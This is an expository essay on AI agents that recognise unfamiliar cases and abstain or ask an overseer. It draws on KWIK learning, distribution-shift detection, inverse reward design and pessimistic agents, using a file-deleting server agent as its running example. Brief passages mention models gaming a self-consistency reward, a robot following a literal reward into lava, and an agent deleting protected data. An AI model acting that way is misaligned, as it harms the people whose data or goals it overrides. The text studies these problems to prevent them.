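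This result gives some support to distance thresholds, and a later section covers agents that ask an overseer when the distance is too large. But the designer has to know $\tau$, and the agent may need an enormous number of examples, because it needs one near almost every place where familiar cases occur. Dividing the range of each feature into ten parts gives 100 cells for two features and ten billion cells for ten features.

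### Abstaining with the new cases in view

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the learner a batch of the new cases, without labels, before it had to decide, so they did not need to assume how those cases differ from the training data. They did assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same and that the true rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. Only the mix of inputs may change, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and then has to recognise cats in paintings.

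Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way. It then looks for another rule in the same class that agrees with $h$ on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It rejects every case on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. With high probability, the share of cases from the old distribution that the learner rejects, plus the share of new cases that it accepts and gets wrong, is then at most $\varepsilon$. With $n$ labelled examples and VC dimension $d$, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better in general. For rectangles on two measurements, $d$ is 4, so 10,000 labelled examples give a bound of roughly 2%, compared with 0.04% if the distribution had not changed.

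Rejectron may still reject all the new cases. The share it rejects is at most the share it would reject from the old distribution plus the statistical distance between the old and new distributions. That distance is 1 if the distributions have nothing in common. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of the algorithm that ignores the training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

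The main weakness for a constraint is that the error rate is an average. If the agent has 10,000 new files and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, it may wrongly accept up to 200 of them, possibly including the only surviving copy of the customer data. The agent also needs the batch in advance, which works better for a weekly clean-up than for a disk that will be full in ten minutes.

Finding rival rules can take too much computation, so *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the whole batch of new cases instead. The learner must accept if the new cases come from the training distribution, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on them. One test in the paper compares the averages of the features, and of products of up to $k$ features, between the training distribution and the new batch, and rejects if any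 differ too much. This takes time of order $d^{O(k)}$, where $d$ is now the number of features. It works for several standard classes of rules when the training distribution has a convenient shape, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the approach to learners that predict numbers. But if the agent knows only that its permitted set is convex, meaning that any point between two permitted points is also permitted, the time required is exponential in $d$, even when the training data follow a bell curve. Testing the whole batch can also miss a single unfamiliar case, because one network among 10,000 files hardly changes the averages.

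*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the training distribution can be anything, rejecting single cases is no harder than rejecting whole batches, because a learner that does the latter can be efficiently converted into one that does the former. Both tasks are probably intractable in this setting, even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. Assumptions about the training distribution help, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) uses them to obtain exponentially faster algorithms for several classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues also found that a learner can handle halfspaces efficiently without such assumptions if, before seeing the new batch, it can ask for the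 labels of cases it chooses. A person would then have to label invented cases, which might be as baffling as the pixel patterns in Yudkowsky's example.

All of these methods have a blind spot, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, makes explicit. For a suitably trained classifier $h$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \lambda + \mathrm{disc} + \varepsilon.$$

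The term $\mathrm{disc}$ measures how differently the old and new inputs are distributed, and the learner can estimate it without labels. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single rule in the class makes on the old and new cases together. Estimating it generally requires labels for the new cases. If the inputs stay exactly the same but the right answer changes for 5% of them, a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect the change. Yet $\lambda$ is at least 0.05, because every rule is wrong about those cases either before or after the change.

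### When the agent's description omits what changed

The right answer can seem to change because the agent's description of a case leaves something out. Let $\phi(x)$ be the agent's description of a case $x$. Every detector so far computes its score from $\phi(x)$, so two cases with the same description get the same score, however different they are. If the server agent records only the last time somebody opened each file, the network again falls among the approved files. It is close to them, the density there is normal, and several trained models may well all predict that deletion is fine.

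An ontological shift often has this structure. The agent's old categories did not separate properties that turn out to matter separately, and the case looks routine until the agent adopts better categories. Stuart Armstrong, who researches how AI systems should extend concepts, calls the breakdown "model splintering". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he explains that a model splinters when the features on which somebody built a goal stop occurring together. He places all such changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in basic physics. Some concepts have one natural successor and others have several. "Temperature", for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels.

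In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system earns reward for images labelled "happy". The happy images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and the others show unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system then gains the ability to change the text and produces unsmiling faces marked "happy". Armstrong wants the system to notice that expression and text no longer match and to generate several hypotheses about what the reward was meant to track.

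The system cannot consider every way features might separate. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. If the images instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features would matter. New unlabelled data can therefore show which distinctions are worth asking about.

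With customer records, an agent that understands how neural networks store training data can see that information may be preserved without being searchable. If the agent learns this a week after deleting the network, it is too late. Armstrong's method depends on the agent's model of the world improving before the agent acts, and on the relevant difference appearing in its data. As a precaution, the agent can recheck old permissions whenever its model changes. For example, if it learns that some program caches contain compressed customer data, it should stop treating "program cache" as a single approved category.

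Armstrong hopes that an AI system could eventually extend concepts safely, and considers the difficulty of this mainly an experimental question. The first step in his method, generating several candidates, is also useful to an agent that doesn't trust its own extrapolation, because the agent can treat two plausible candidates as a reason for caution.

### Whether language models notice what they cannot answer

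A language model was probably trained on text about how neural networks can memorise their training data, so it may already represent the distinction that the simple server agent lacked. It still has to use that distinction when deciding whether to act. Researchers have tested a related ability by asking models questions that have no definite answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises or unknown answers, and others lacked necessary information, such as a question about a dog's drug dose that left out the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to give a definite answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A smaller language model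 judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample checked by people, so small differences between models mean little.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

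The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that large reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that training which rewards only correct, checkable answers encourages models to give a definite answer to everything. A system prompt describing when to abstain led models to abstain in more of the cases where they should, without many more unnecessary abstentions, so part of the problem may be easy to fix.

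Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train the ability directly. A model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. After 30 rounds, the consistency of Llama 3.1 8B's judgements about its own tasks rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 39.2% to 48.3%. The headline gain of 28% is Llama's relative improvement, or about nine percentage points.

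The reward measures agreement rather than truth, so a model that is consistently wrong about its abilities earns as much as one that is consistently right. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were too easy or needlessly complicated, which the models had started to produce to get agreement. An outside test with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions is more informative. Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. But if F1 treats one class as positive, as it usually does, a model that put every question in that class would score 66.7%. The trained Llama model is below this, and the trained Qwen model is barely above it.

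These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, many of them small, and current models may do much better. Greater general ability is not good evidence that they do, because accuracy and abstention moved in opposite directions in the reasoning comparisons. The test questions also differ from the server agent's problem, since a question that omits a dog's weight is visibly incomplete, while "may I delete this file?" looks complete to an agent that has not noticed the two meanings of "record".

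## Learning that says "I don't know" instead of guessing

In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a single wrong answer counts as total failure, so the learner has no incentive to guess. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) developed it in *Knows What It Knows* for agents whose choices determine what they observe.

In the KWIK paper's first example, an agent repeatedly travels from one end of a small road network to the other. Each road has three known properties, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. The lowest-cost route of the three costs 12 and the middle one costs 13. An agent that tries the middle route first might fit weights to the costs it observed, estimate that both other routes cost 14, and take the middle route forever. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from its data. If it has observed the costs of roads with properties [1,1,1] and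 [1,0,0], it can find the cost of [0,1,1] by subtraction. The data don't determine the cost of [0,0,1], so the agent tries the route that contains such a road, and that route turns out to have the lowest cost.

In this example, the agent acts to find out what it doesn't know. That would be a bad way to learn whether the trained network is a customer record, because the agent would have to delete the network and see whether anyone objected. When a constraint is at stake, an agent that doesn't know has to ask a human instead (the section on asking an overseer covers bounds for agents whose actions are irreversible).

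### The protocol

Li and colleagues define KWIK learning as a repeated interaction between a learner and its environment:

1. Both know the set of hypotheses $H$, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$.
2. The environment picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from $H$, and may choose whichever makes the learner's job hardest.
3. In each round, the environment picks a case $x$, again as unhelpfully as it likes. The learner either gives an answer $\hat{y}$ or says "I don't know", written $\bot$.
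4. If the learner answers, it must be accurate, so that $|\hat{y} - h^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure.
5. If the learner says "I don't know", it observes the right answer, or a noisy version of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, which ideally grows only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe $H$. If the concept is yes-or-no and the overseer always answers correctly, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ play no role, and the learner must never give a wrong answer.

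Two older standards differ from this one in what they limit:

| | PAC learning | Mistake-bound learning | KWIK learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the cases | A fixed random source | An adversary | An adversary |
| When the learner sees the right answer | For an initial batch | After each mistake | After each "I don't know" |
| What the guarantee limits | The share of later cases it gets wrong | The number of mistakes | The number of "I don't know"s |

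PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the earlier calculation with 480 labelled files gave a PAC guarantee. KWIK and mistake-bound guarantees don't require future files to come from the same source as the labelled ones, which makes them better suited to novel cases. But a mistake-bound learner may make its mistakes on any cases, including the most important ones.

Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have said "I don't know". The reverse conversion can make the bound exponentially larger, as the number of questions below shows.

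KWIK learning also differs from active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reliable prediction* warns that active learners may ask people "weird" questions, much like Yudkowsky's pixel patterns, instead of informative ones. A KWIK learner asks only about cases that come up, which keeps its questions realistic, but it can't learn faster by choosing the most useful ones.

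### The enumeration algorithm

The simplest general method keeps a version space, which at first contains every hypothesis in $H$. For each new case, the learner computes the prediction of every remaining hypothesis. If the predictions are all the same, it gives that answer. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know", receives the right answer, and removes every hypothesis that got the case wrong.

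If $H$ is finite and the answers are correct, this learner never makes a mistake and says "I don't know" at most $|H|-1$ times. The true hypothesis matches every answer, so the learner never removes it, and when the remaining hypotheses all agree, they are right. When they disagree, the learner says "I don't know" and uses the correct answer to remove at least one of the $|H|-1$ false hypotheses.

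How useful this is depends on how much the hypotheses rule out in advance. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there without another regular, the peacemaker. With 20 regulars, there are more than a million possible groups, and an owner who memorised the outcome for each might need as many observations. But there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 379 observations.

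The server agent can use the same method. Suppose it describes each item by four yes-or-no features: whether it identifies a customer, is stored as rows, is the only remaining copy, and is readable without special software. An item with the first three features but not the fourth is written as 1110. The agent assumes an item is protected if it has all the features on some list, which may contain any number of the four, including none. That gives $2^4 = 16$ hypotheses. Suppose the true rule is that an item is protected if it identifies a customer and is the only remaining copy.

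| Item | What it might be | Overseer's answer | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | The only copy of a customer database, in an obsolete format | protected | 8 |
| 1100 | A duplicate of a different customer database, in the same format | not protected | 4 |
| 0010 | The only copy of an office floor plan, in an obsolete format | not protected | 3 |
| 1010 | The only recording of a customer's phone call, in an obsolete format | protected | 1 |

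The obsolete database is protected even though it needs special software, so the agent drops the eight hypotheses that require readability. The duplicate isn't protected, which leaves only hypotheses that require an item to be the last copy. The floor plan is a last copy but isn't protected, so being the last copy is not enough. The phone call is protected even though it isn't stored as rows, which leaves only the true rule. The agent can now classify all sixteen kinds of item after asking four questions, fewer than the fifteen the bound allowed.

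It also stopped asking about some items before it knew the whole rule. After the second answer, every remaining hypothesis implied that an item with another copy isn't protected.

### When a feature has no settled value

The trained network isn't stored as rows, and nobody can read it without special software. If it counts as the only remaining copy of what the customers wrote, its last three digits are 010. Nobody has decided the first digit, which depends on whether a network that can reproduce some customers' messages, with errors, "identifies a customer".

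The learner sees only the four digits that the agent's perception produces, not the network. If perception fills in a 1, the item is 1010, and the learner answers "protected". If perception fills in a 0, the item is 0010, and the learner answers "not protected", so the agent may delete the network. The learner doesn't say "I don't know" in either case, because only one hypothesis is left and no other can give a conflicting answer. The theorem still holds, since both answers are correct for the items that the digits describe, but the agent had already guessed when its perception filled in the digit.

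A designer could let perception mark the digit as unknown. The learner would then check both 0010 and 1010, find that the answers differ, and ask. If the network had a complete backup, the learner would classify both versions as "not protected" and wouldn't need to ask. This requires perception to detect that the digit is uncertain, so the detection problem remains.

The overseer's answer would also have been harder to learn from if the agent had met the network before the phone call, with three hypotheses left. When only the true rule remains, the agent can conclude from "protected" that the network counts as identifying customers. With three hypotheses left, "not protected" could have meant either that the network doesn't identify customers or that protected items have to be stored as rows, and the agent couldn't have removed any hypothesis without guessing which was meant.

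### How many questions the learner may need

The agent was lucky with its four items. Suppose that only items with all four features are protected, and that items arrive in order of how many features they have, beginning with 0000. The overseer says "not protected" each time, which removes only the hypothesis that requires exactly that item's features. The agent needs all fifteen questions. With $n$ features, the same order takes $2^n - 1$ questions, and no other method could safely use fewer, because each item might still be protected.

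Li and colleagues give a lower bound of order $2^{n/2}$ on the number of questions needed to learn conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions to hold together. A learner that may make mistakes can learn them with at most $n+1$ mistakes. For 40 features, ignoring constants, the bounds are about a million questions and 41 mistakes. An overseer who answered 100 questions a day would need almost 29 years to answer a million. The order described above would require about 1.1 trillion questions.

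The learner that makes only 41 mistakes does so by answering "no" whenever it is unsure. As with narrow concepts, this is cautious only if the conjunction defines what the agent may delete. If the conjunction instead defines what is protected, each mistake could lead the agent to destroy something the company wanted to keep.

Unreliable answers also raise the cost, since a single wrong one can remove the true hypothesis. A more robust learner can estimate how likely people are to call an item protected, like someone estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Li and colleagues show that the number of observations it needs is

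$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

To be 99% sure that its estimate for one kind of item is within 0.1 of the true value, the agent needs 265 answers about that kind. To be 99% sure that all sixteen estimates are that accurate, it needs 404 answers for each kind, or 6,464 in total. If the answers were reliable, the agent would need only sixteen, one for each kind, even if it just memorised them. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but one overseer who is asked the same question 404 times will probably repeat the same mistake.

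### Allowing a few mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make up to $k$ mistakes and see the right answer after every case. Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of questions. If exactly one of $2^n$ possible items is protected, a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask about $2^n - 1$ of them. A learner allowed one mistake never has to ask, because it can answer "not protected" until it is wrong, and then it knows the rule. For the server agent, though, that mistake would mean deleting the only item it was supposed to keep.

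For any finite $H$, a learner that is allowed one mistake can predict with the majority of its remaining hypotheses whenever fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them disagree. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". Before its mistake, each "I don't know" removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses, so it gives this answer at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ times. If the majority is wrong, fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses remain, and the learner can switch to the enumeration algorithm. In total, it says "I don't know" at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$ times. For 10,000 hypotheses, this reduces the bound from 9,999 to 200.

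Adjusting the cut-off after each case improves this to about $\sqrt{2|H|}$, or 141 questions. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when only two eggs are available. With $k$ permitted mistakes, the bound is

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)},$$

which is 40 questions for 10,000 hypotheses and three mistakes.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found a way to calculate, for any set of hypotheses, exactly how many mistakes and "I don't know"s the best possible learner needs in the worst case. Suppose the company allows deletion of files above a certain age, with 1,000 possible cut-offs. The combined total is 999 if the learner may never be wrong, 44 if it may be wrong once, and 18 if it may be wrong twice. A learner that could choose which ages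 to ask about could find the cut-off without mistakes in ten questions, by repeatedly halving the range.

These bounds count wrongly deleting a file and wrongly keeping one as the same kind of error. But another of Sayedi and colleagues' algorithms makes errors in only one direction. It learns disjunctions, rules that apply when at least one of several conditions holds. Suppose an item is protected if it has any feature on an unknown list of warning signs, such as identifying a customer or being relevant to a lawsuit. The agent tracks which features it knows are warning signs, which it knows are harmless, and which are undecided. An item with a known warning sign is protected, and an item with only harmless features isn't. Otherwise, the agent says "I don't know" if the item has one undecided feature and "protected" if it has two or more.

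All of this agent's mistakes are over-cautious, because "protected" is the only answer it ever guesses. Each mistake shows that at least two undecided features are harmless, and each "I don't know" settles one feature. If the agent makes $M$ mistakes among $n$ features, it therefore asks at most $n - 2M$ questions, and it can't make more than $n/2$ mistakes. With 40 features, it makes at most 20 unnecessary refusals, and its unnecessary refusals and questions total at most 40.

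This is far better than a million questions, and seems to me the most useful of these results for a constraint. It works only if the rule is a list of warning signs and the designer has included every relevant feature. Someone also has to tell the agent when it has kept a file unnecessarily.

### When the true rule is not among the hypotheses

Like the guarantee for the tightest rectangle, KWIK's guarantee of never being wrong depends on realizability. Suppose the company also wants to keep readable backups of customer data. An item is then protected if it identifies a customer and is either the only remaining copy or readable without special software. No list of required features expresses this rule. The overseer would give the same four answers as before, so the agent would still conclude that only last copies are protected and would delete a readable backup without asking.

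The enumeration algorithm can detect a problem if an answer contradicts all its remaining hypotheses. But under Li and colleagues' protocol, the learner sees the right answer only after saying "I don't know", and this agent has stopped saying it. They require the limit on questions to hold even when the truth lies outside $H$, although the learner's answers may then be inaccurate. A learner that meets this requirement must eventually stop asking, whether or not it has learned the right rule.

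The designer could add more hypotheses. Li and colleagues show how to combine several sets by running a learner for each and saying "I don't know" if any of them does, or if they disagree. For $m$ sets, the limit on questions is the sum of the separate limits plus $m-1$. Adding all sixteen disjunctions to the sixteen conjunctions would raise the limit from 15 questions to 31, but neither set contains the rule about backups. The designer could instead include every possible rule on the four features. The agent would then have to ask about each of the sixteen kinds of item, because it could infer nothing about one kind from an answer about another. With 40 features, there are about 1.1 trillion kinds. Even including every possible rule on the features fails if the correct rule depends on something the agent doesn't record.

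Li and colleagues left learning when the truth lies outside $H$ as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the definition so that $H$ need only contain an approximation of the truth. An efficient learner of this kind can still be part of an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but they found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Approximation also makes more sense for a travel cost, where an estimate of 12.1 is close to 12, than for a deletion, where "may delete" isn't close to "protected".

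For yes-or-no rules, Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that if the truth may differ from the agent's hypothesis on up to $l$ items and the agent may make fewer than $l$ mistakes, there are cases in which no limit on the number of questions is possible. Suppose the agent has a single hypothesis, the truth differs from it on at most one item, and the agent must never be wrong. Any new item might be the exception, so the agent has to ask about every one until the exception appears, which may never happen.

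If $H$ is finite and the number of permitted mistakes $k$ is at least $l$, the total number of mistakes and "I don't know"s is at most $e(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}$. For the sixteen hypotheses and one exception, this limit is 86 with one permitted mistake and 32 with two. But a mistake on an unforeseen exception to a constraint may be unacceptable.

Realizability was also the main objection in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2017. The real world won't be among an agent's hypotheses, because those have to fit inside the agent. The talk proposed a Bayesian version of the problem. The agent has a prior $Q$, a probability distribution over possible rules, which is wrong in some unknown way, and $P$ is the "true" prior. The agent should do almost as well as if it knew $P$. To make this possible,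 the talk assumes that $Q$ contains a "grain of truth":

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f) \quad \text{for every rule } f.$$

Here $k$ measures how far the agent's prior may fall short. Summing the inequality over any set of rules $A$ gives $P(A) \le kQ(A)$. Let $A$ be all the rules under which the agent's plan for asking and acting would at some point delete a protected item. If the agent gives $A$ a probability of one in a million and $k$ is 1,000, the probability under $P$ is at most one in 1,000. An agent can therefore allow for a bad prior by requiring a much lower probability of harm than it would otherwise accept, though this usually means asking more questions.

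The agent doesn't know $k$, so the designer has to choose a value. If $Q$ gives zero probability to a rule that has positive probability under $P$, no value is large enough. The grain of truth is therefore still a form of realizability, though a weaker one. According to the talk, early results suggested that an agent could perform well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, but the work was unfinished.

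### Version spaces that tolerate errors

Some newer systems give up the guarantee to cope with wrong answers and many features. *STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2024; 2026 version at the machine learning conference ICML) describes an algorithm for agents that people teach by grading their actions as correct or incorrect. The algorithm learns when an action is allowed, and would typically learn a rule such as "delete a file if it is temporary and has a copy".

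An ordinary decision-tree learner sorts examples with a series of tests on their features, choosing at each step the test that best separates correct actions from incorrect ones. STAND instead keeps every test that does nearly as well as the best, typically within 10%. It therefore stores, in compact form, all the trees such a learner might have chosen. For each group of examples at the end of a branch, it also records the features they all share. Its certainty about a new case is highest when the trees agree and the case has those shared features.

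This second condition makes STAND more cautious than a simple vote among trees. Suppose every file the overseer approved for deletion had a copy elsewhere, but the trees distinguish those files from others by age alone. The trees might all classify an old neural network as deletable. STAND would still assign the network a lower certainty than an old temporary file, because the network has no copy.

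Weitekamp and colleagues tested STAND on artificial rules with 400 features and 100 graded examples, only 20 of them negative. It classified 92.8% of new cases correctly, compared with 88.6% for a single decision tree and 55.5% for an earlier version-space method. When STAND rated an action as 100% certain to be correct, the action was correct 99.71% of the time. On larger datasets with some wrong labels, STAND did about as well as other tree-based methods, whereas a conventional version space would have collapsed.

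This would still fail the KWIK standard, because about three in every 1,000 "certain" actions were wrong. The test cases also came from the same source as the training cases, so the 99.71% figure is weak evidence of how STAND would do on novel ones. Its certainty is more useful as a guide for the teacher. *AI2T* (2024), which describes a system for building automated tutors with STAND, reports that STAND's certainty about individual unseen examples tends to rise as its performance on new cases improves. In Weitekamp and colleagues' tests, once the learner had seen about ten examples, 60–70% of the noticeable changes in certainty were towards the right answer, compared with little more than 50% for the other methods. A teacher can therefore treat rising certainty as a rough sign that training is going well, but the latest change for any single case still has a good chance of being in the wrong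 direction.

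## Acting on the worst plausible interpretation

A learner that says "I don't know" whenever its hypotheses disagree may ask unnecessary questions. Suppose the server agent can move the trained network to archive storage instead of deleting it. If the network counts as a customer record, the record survives, and if it doesn't, the company pays a small storage bill. The agent's hypotheses differ on whether the network is a customer record, but archiving it is acceptable under all of them, so the agent can go ahead without asking. More generally, the agent can score each plan by its outcome under whichever plausible hypothesis is worst for that plan, and choose the plan with the best score.

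The result depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. It may leave out the true one if it considers too few, but if it considers too many, every plan is a disaster under at least one of them.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose designers write a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function as written drives straight through the lava.

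Their robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants, and considers which maps she had in mind when she wrote it. None of them contained lava. Adding a severe lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava.

To make this precise, describe each route by a list of features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and let its reward be a weighted sum of them. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she would really want, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the average features the robot collects when it follows $\tilde{w}$ on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write functions that work well there:

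$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(b\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

The number $b$ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability distribution over $w^*$ given the reward she wrote. On a map without lava, the lava entry of $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever Alice writes, so her choice gives no information about the lava weight. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, its beliefs about the lava weight don't change.

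Being unsure about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the shortest route takes 6 steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour around the lava takes 10 steps. The robot considers lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely. The shortest route then scores −26, −6 or +14, for an average of −6, which is better than the detour's −10. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives through the lava, because it in effect plans with the average weight of zero. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, since −10 is better than −26.

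### What the lava experiment showed

In the experiment, the simulated training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test map. When each terrain had its own feature, a robot that combined inference with worst-case planning avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but one of them mistook lava for the target. The robot that planned for the worst case headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

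A more realistic version gave the robot 50 numerical measurements of each cell and no lava feature. The method worked about as well as before when the designer fitted the reward directly to the measurements. Both the method and the literal robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, much as the server agent's perception had to classify whether the network "identifies a customer" before the learner saw it.

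Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change the decision. Suppose deleting a file is 2 points better than archiving it on one reading of a rule and 1 point worse on another. If archiving counts as zero, deleting has a worst case of −1, so the agent archives. If deleting counts as zero, archiving has a worst case of −2, so the agent deletes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by using the average features from training as the zero point, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps.

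They also acknowledged that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had never seen gold. And the method's hypotheses must include a good approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by red, green and blue colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what Alice wants.

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to collect more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treats each one as an observation. (Active inverse reward design, which uses the posterior to choose questions, comes in a later section.)

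### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extended worst-case planning to an agent's entire model of the world. Earlier, Gaskett (2003) had found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Later methods considered only outcomes within some margin of error, but they assumed that the agent already knew roughly how every action worked in every state, including the failures it was supposed to avoid.

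Cohen and Hutter's agent has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these as it learns. At every step, it ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the resulting set and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted future reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$, the agent follows

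$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Values range from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst possible outcome. If even the best policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent lets its overseer, whom Cohen and Hutter call a mentor, choose the action.

Suppose the server agent has three models and two options:

| Model | Probability | Value of deleting | Value of archiving |
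|---|---|---|---|
| The network is a useless file | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The network is a customer record | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The network is a record, and archiving would ruin it | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected value would delete the network, because deleting is worth 0.81 on average and archiving only 0.672. At $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent must consider the first two models, which together have a probability of 0.97. Across those two models, the worst case is 0 for deleting and 0.6 for archiving, so the agent archives. At $\beta = 0.98$, it must consider all three models. Both options then have a worst case of 0, so the agent defers.

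This last result depends on the agent having no safe option of modest value. If leaving the file alone were worth 0.2 under all three models, the agent would have a plan with a positive worst case, and the rule would no longer require it to ask.

The agent might still ask the overseer, because Cohen and Hutter added a second rule for when to ask. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the overseer at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the overseer would do. It asks when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An agent that would otherwise archive the file, with a worst case of 0.6, then asks 15% of the time. An agent that would otherwise leave the file alone, with a worst case of 0.2, asks 35% of the time. Without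 this rule, a pessimistic agent might never find out that one of its worst-case predictions was wrong.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking eventually falls to zero and that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the overseer's. They gave no limit on how long either takes.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, $\mu$ the true world-model and $w(\mu)$ the probability the agent gave it at the start. With probability at least

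$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own choosing. The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof, which imagines a "doomsday copy" of the true model. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, and from then on it predicts zero reward forever.

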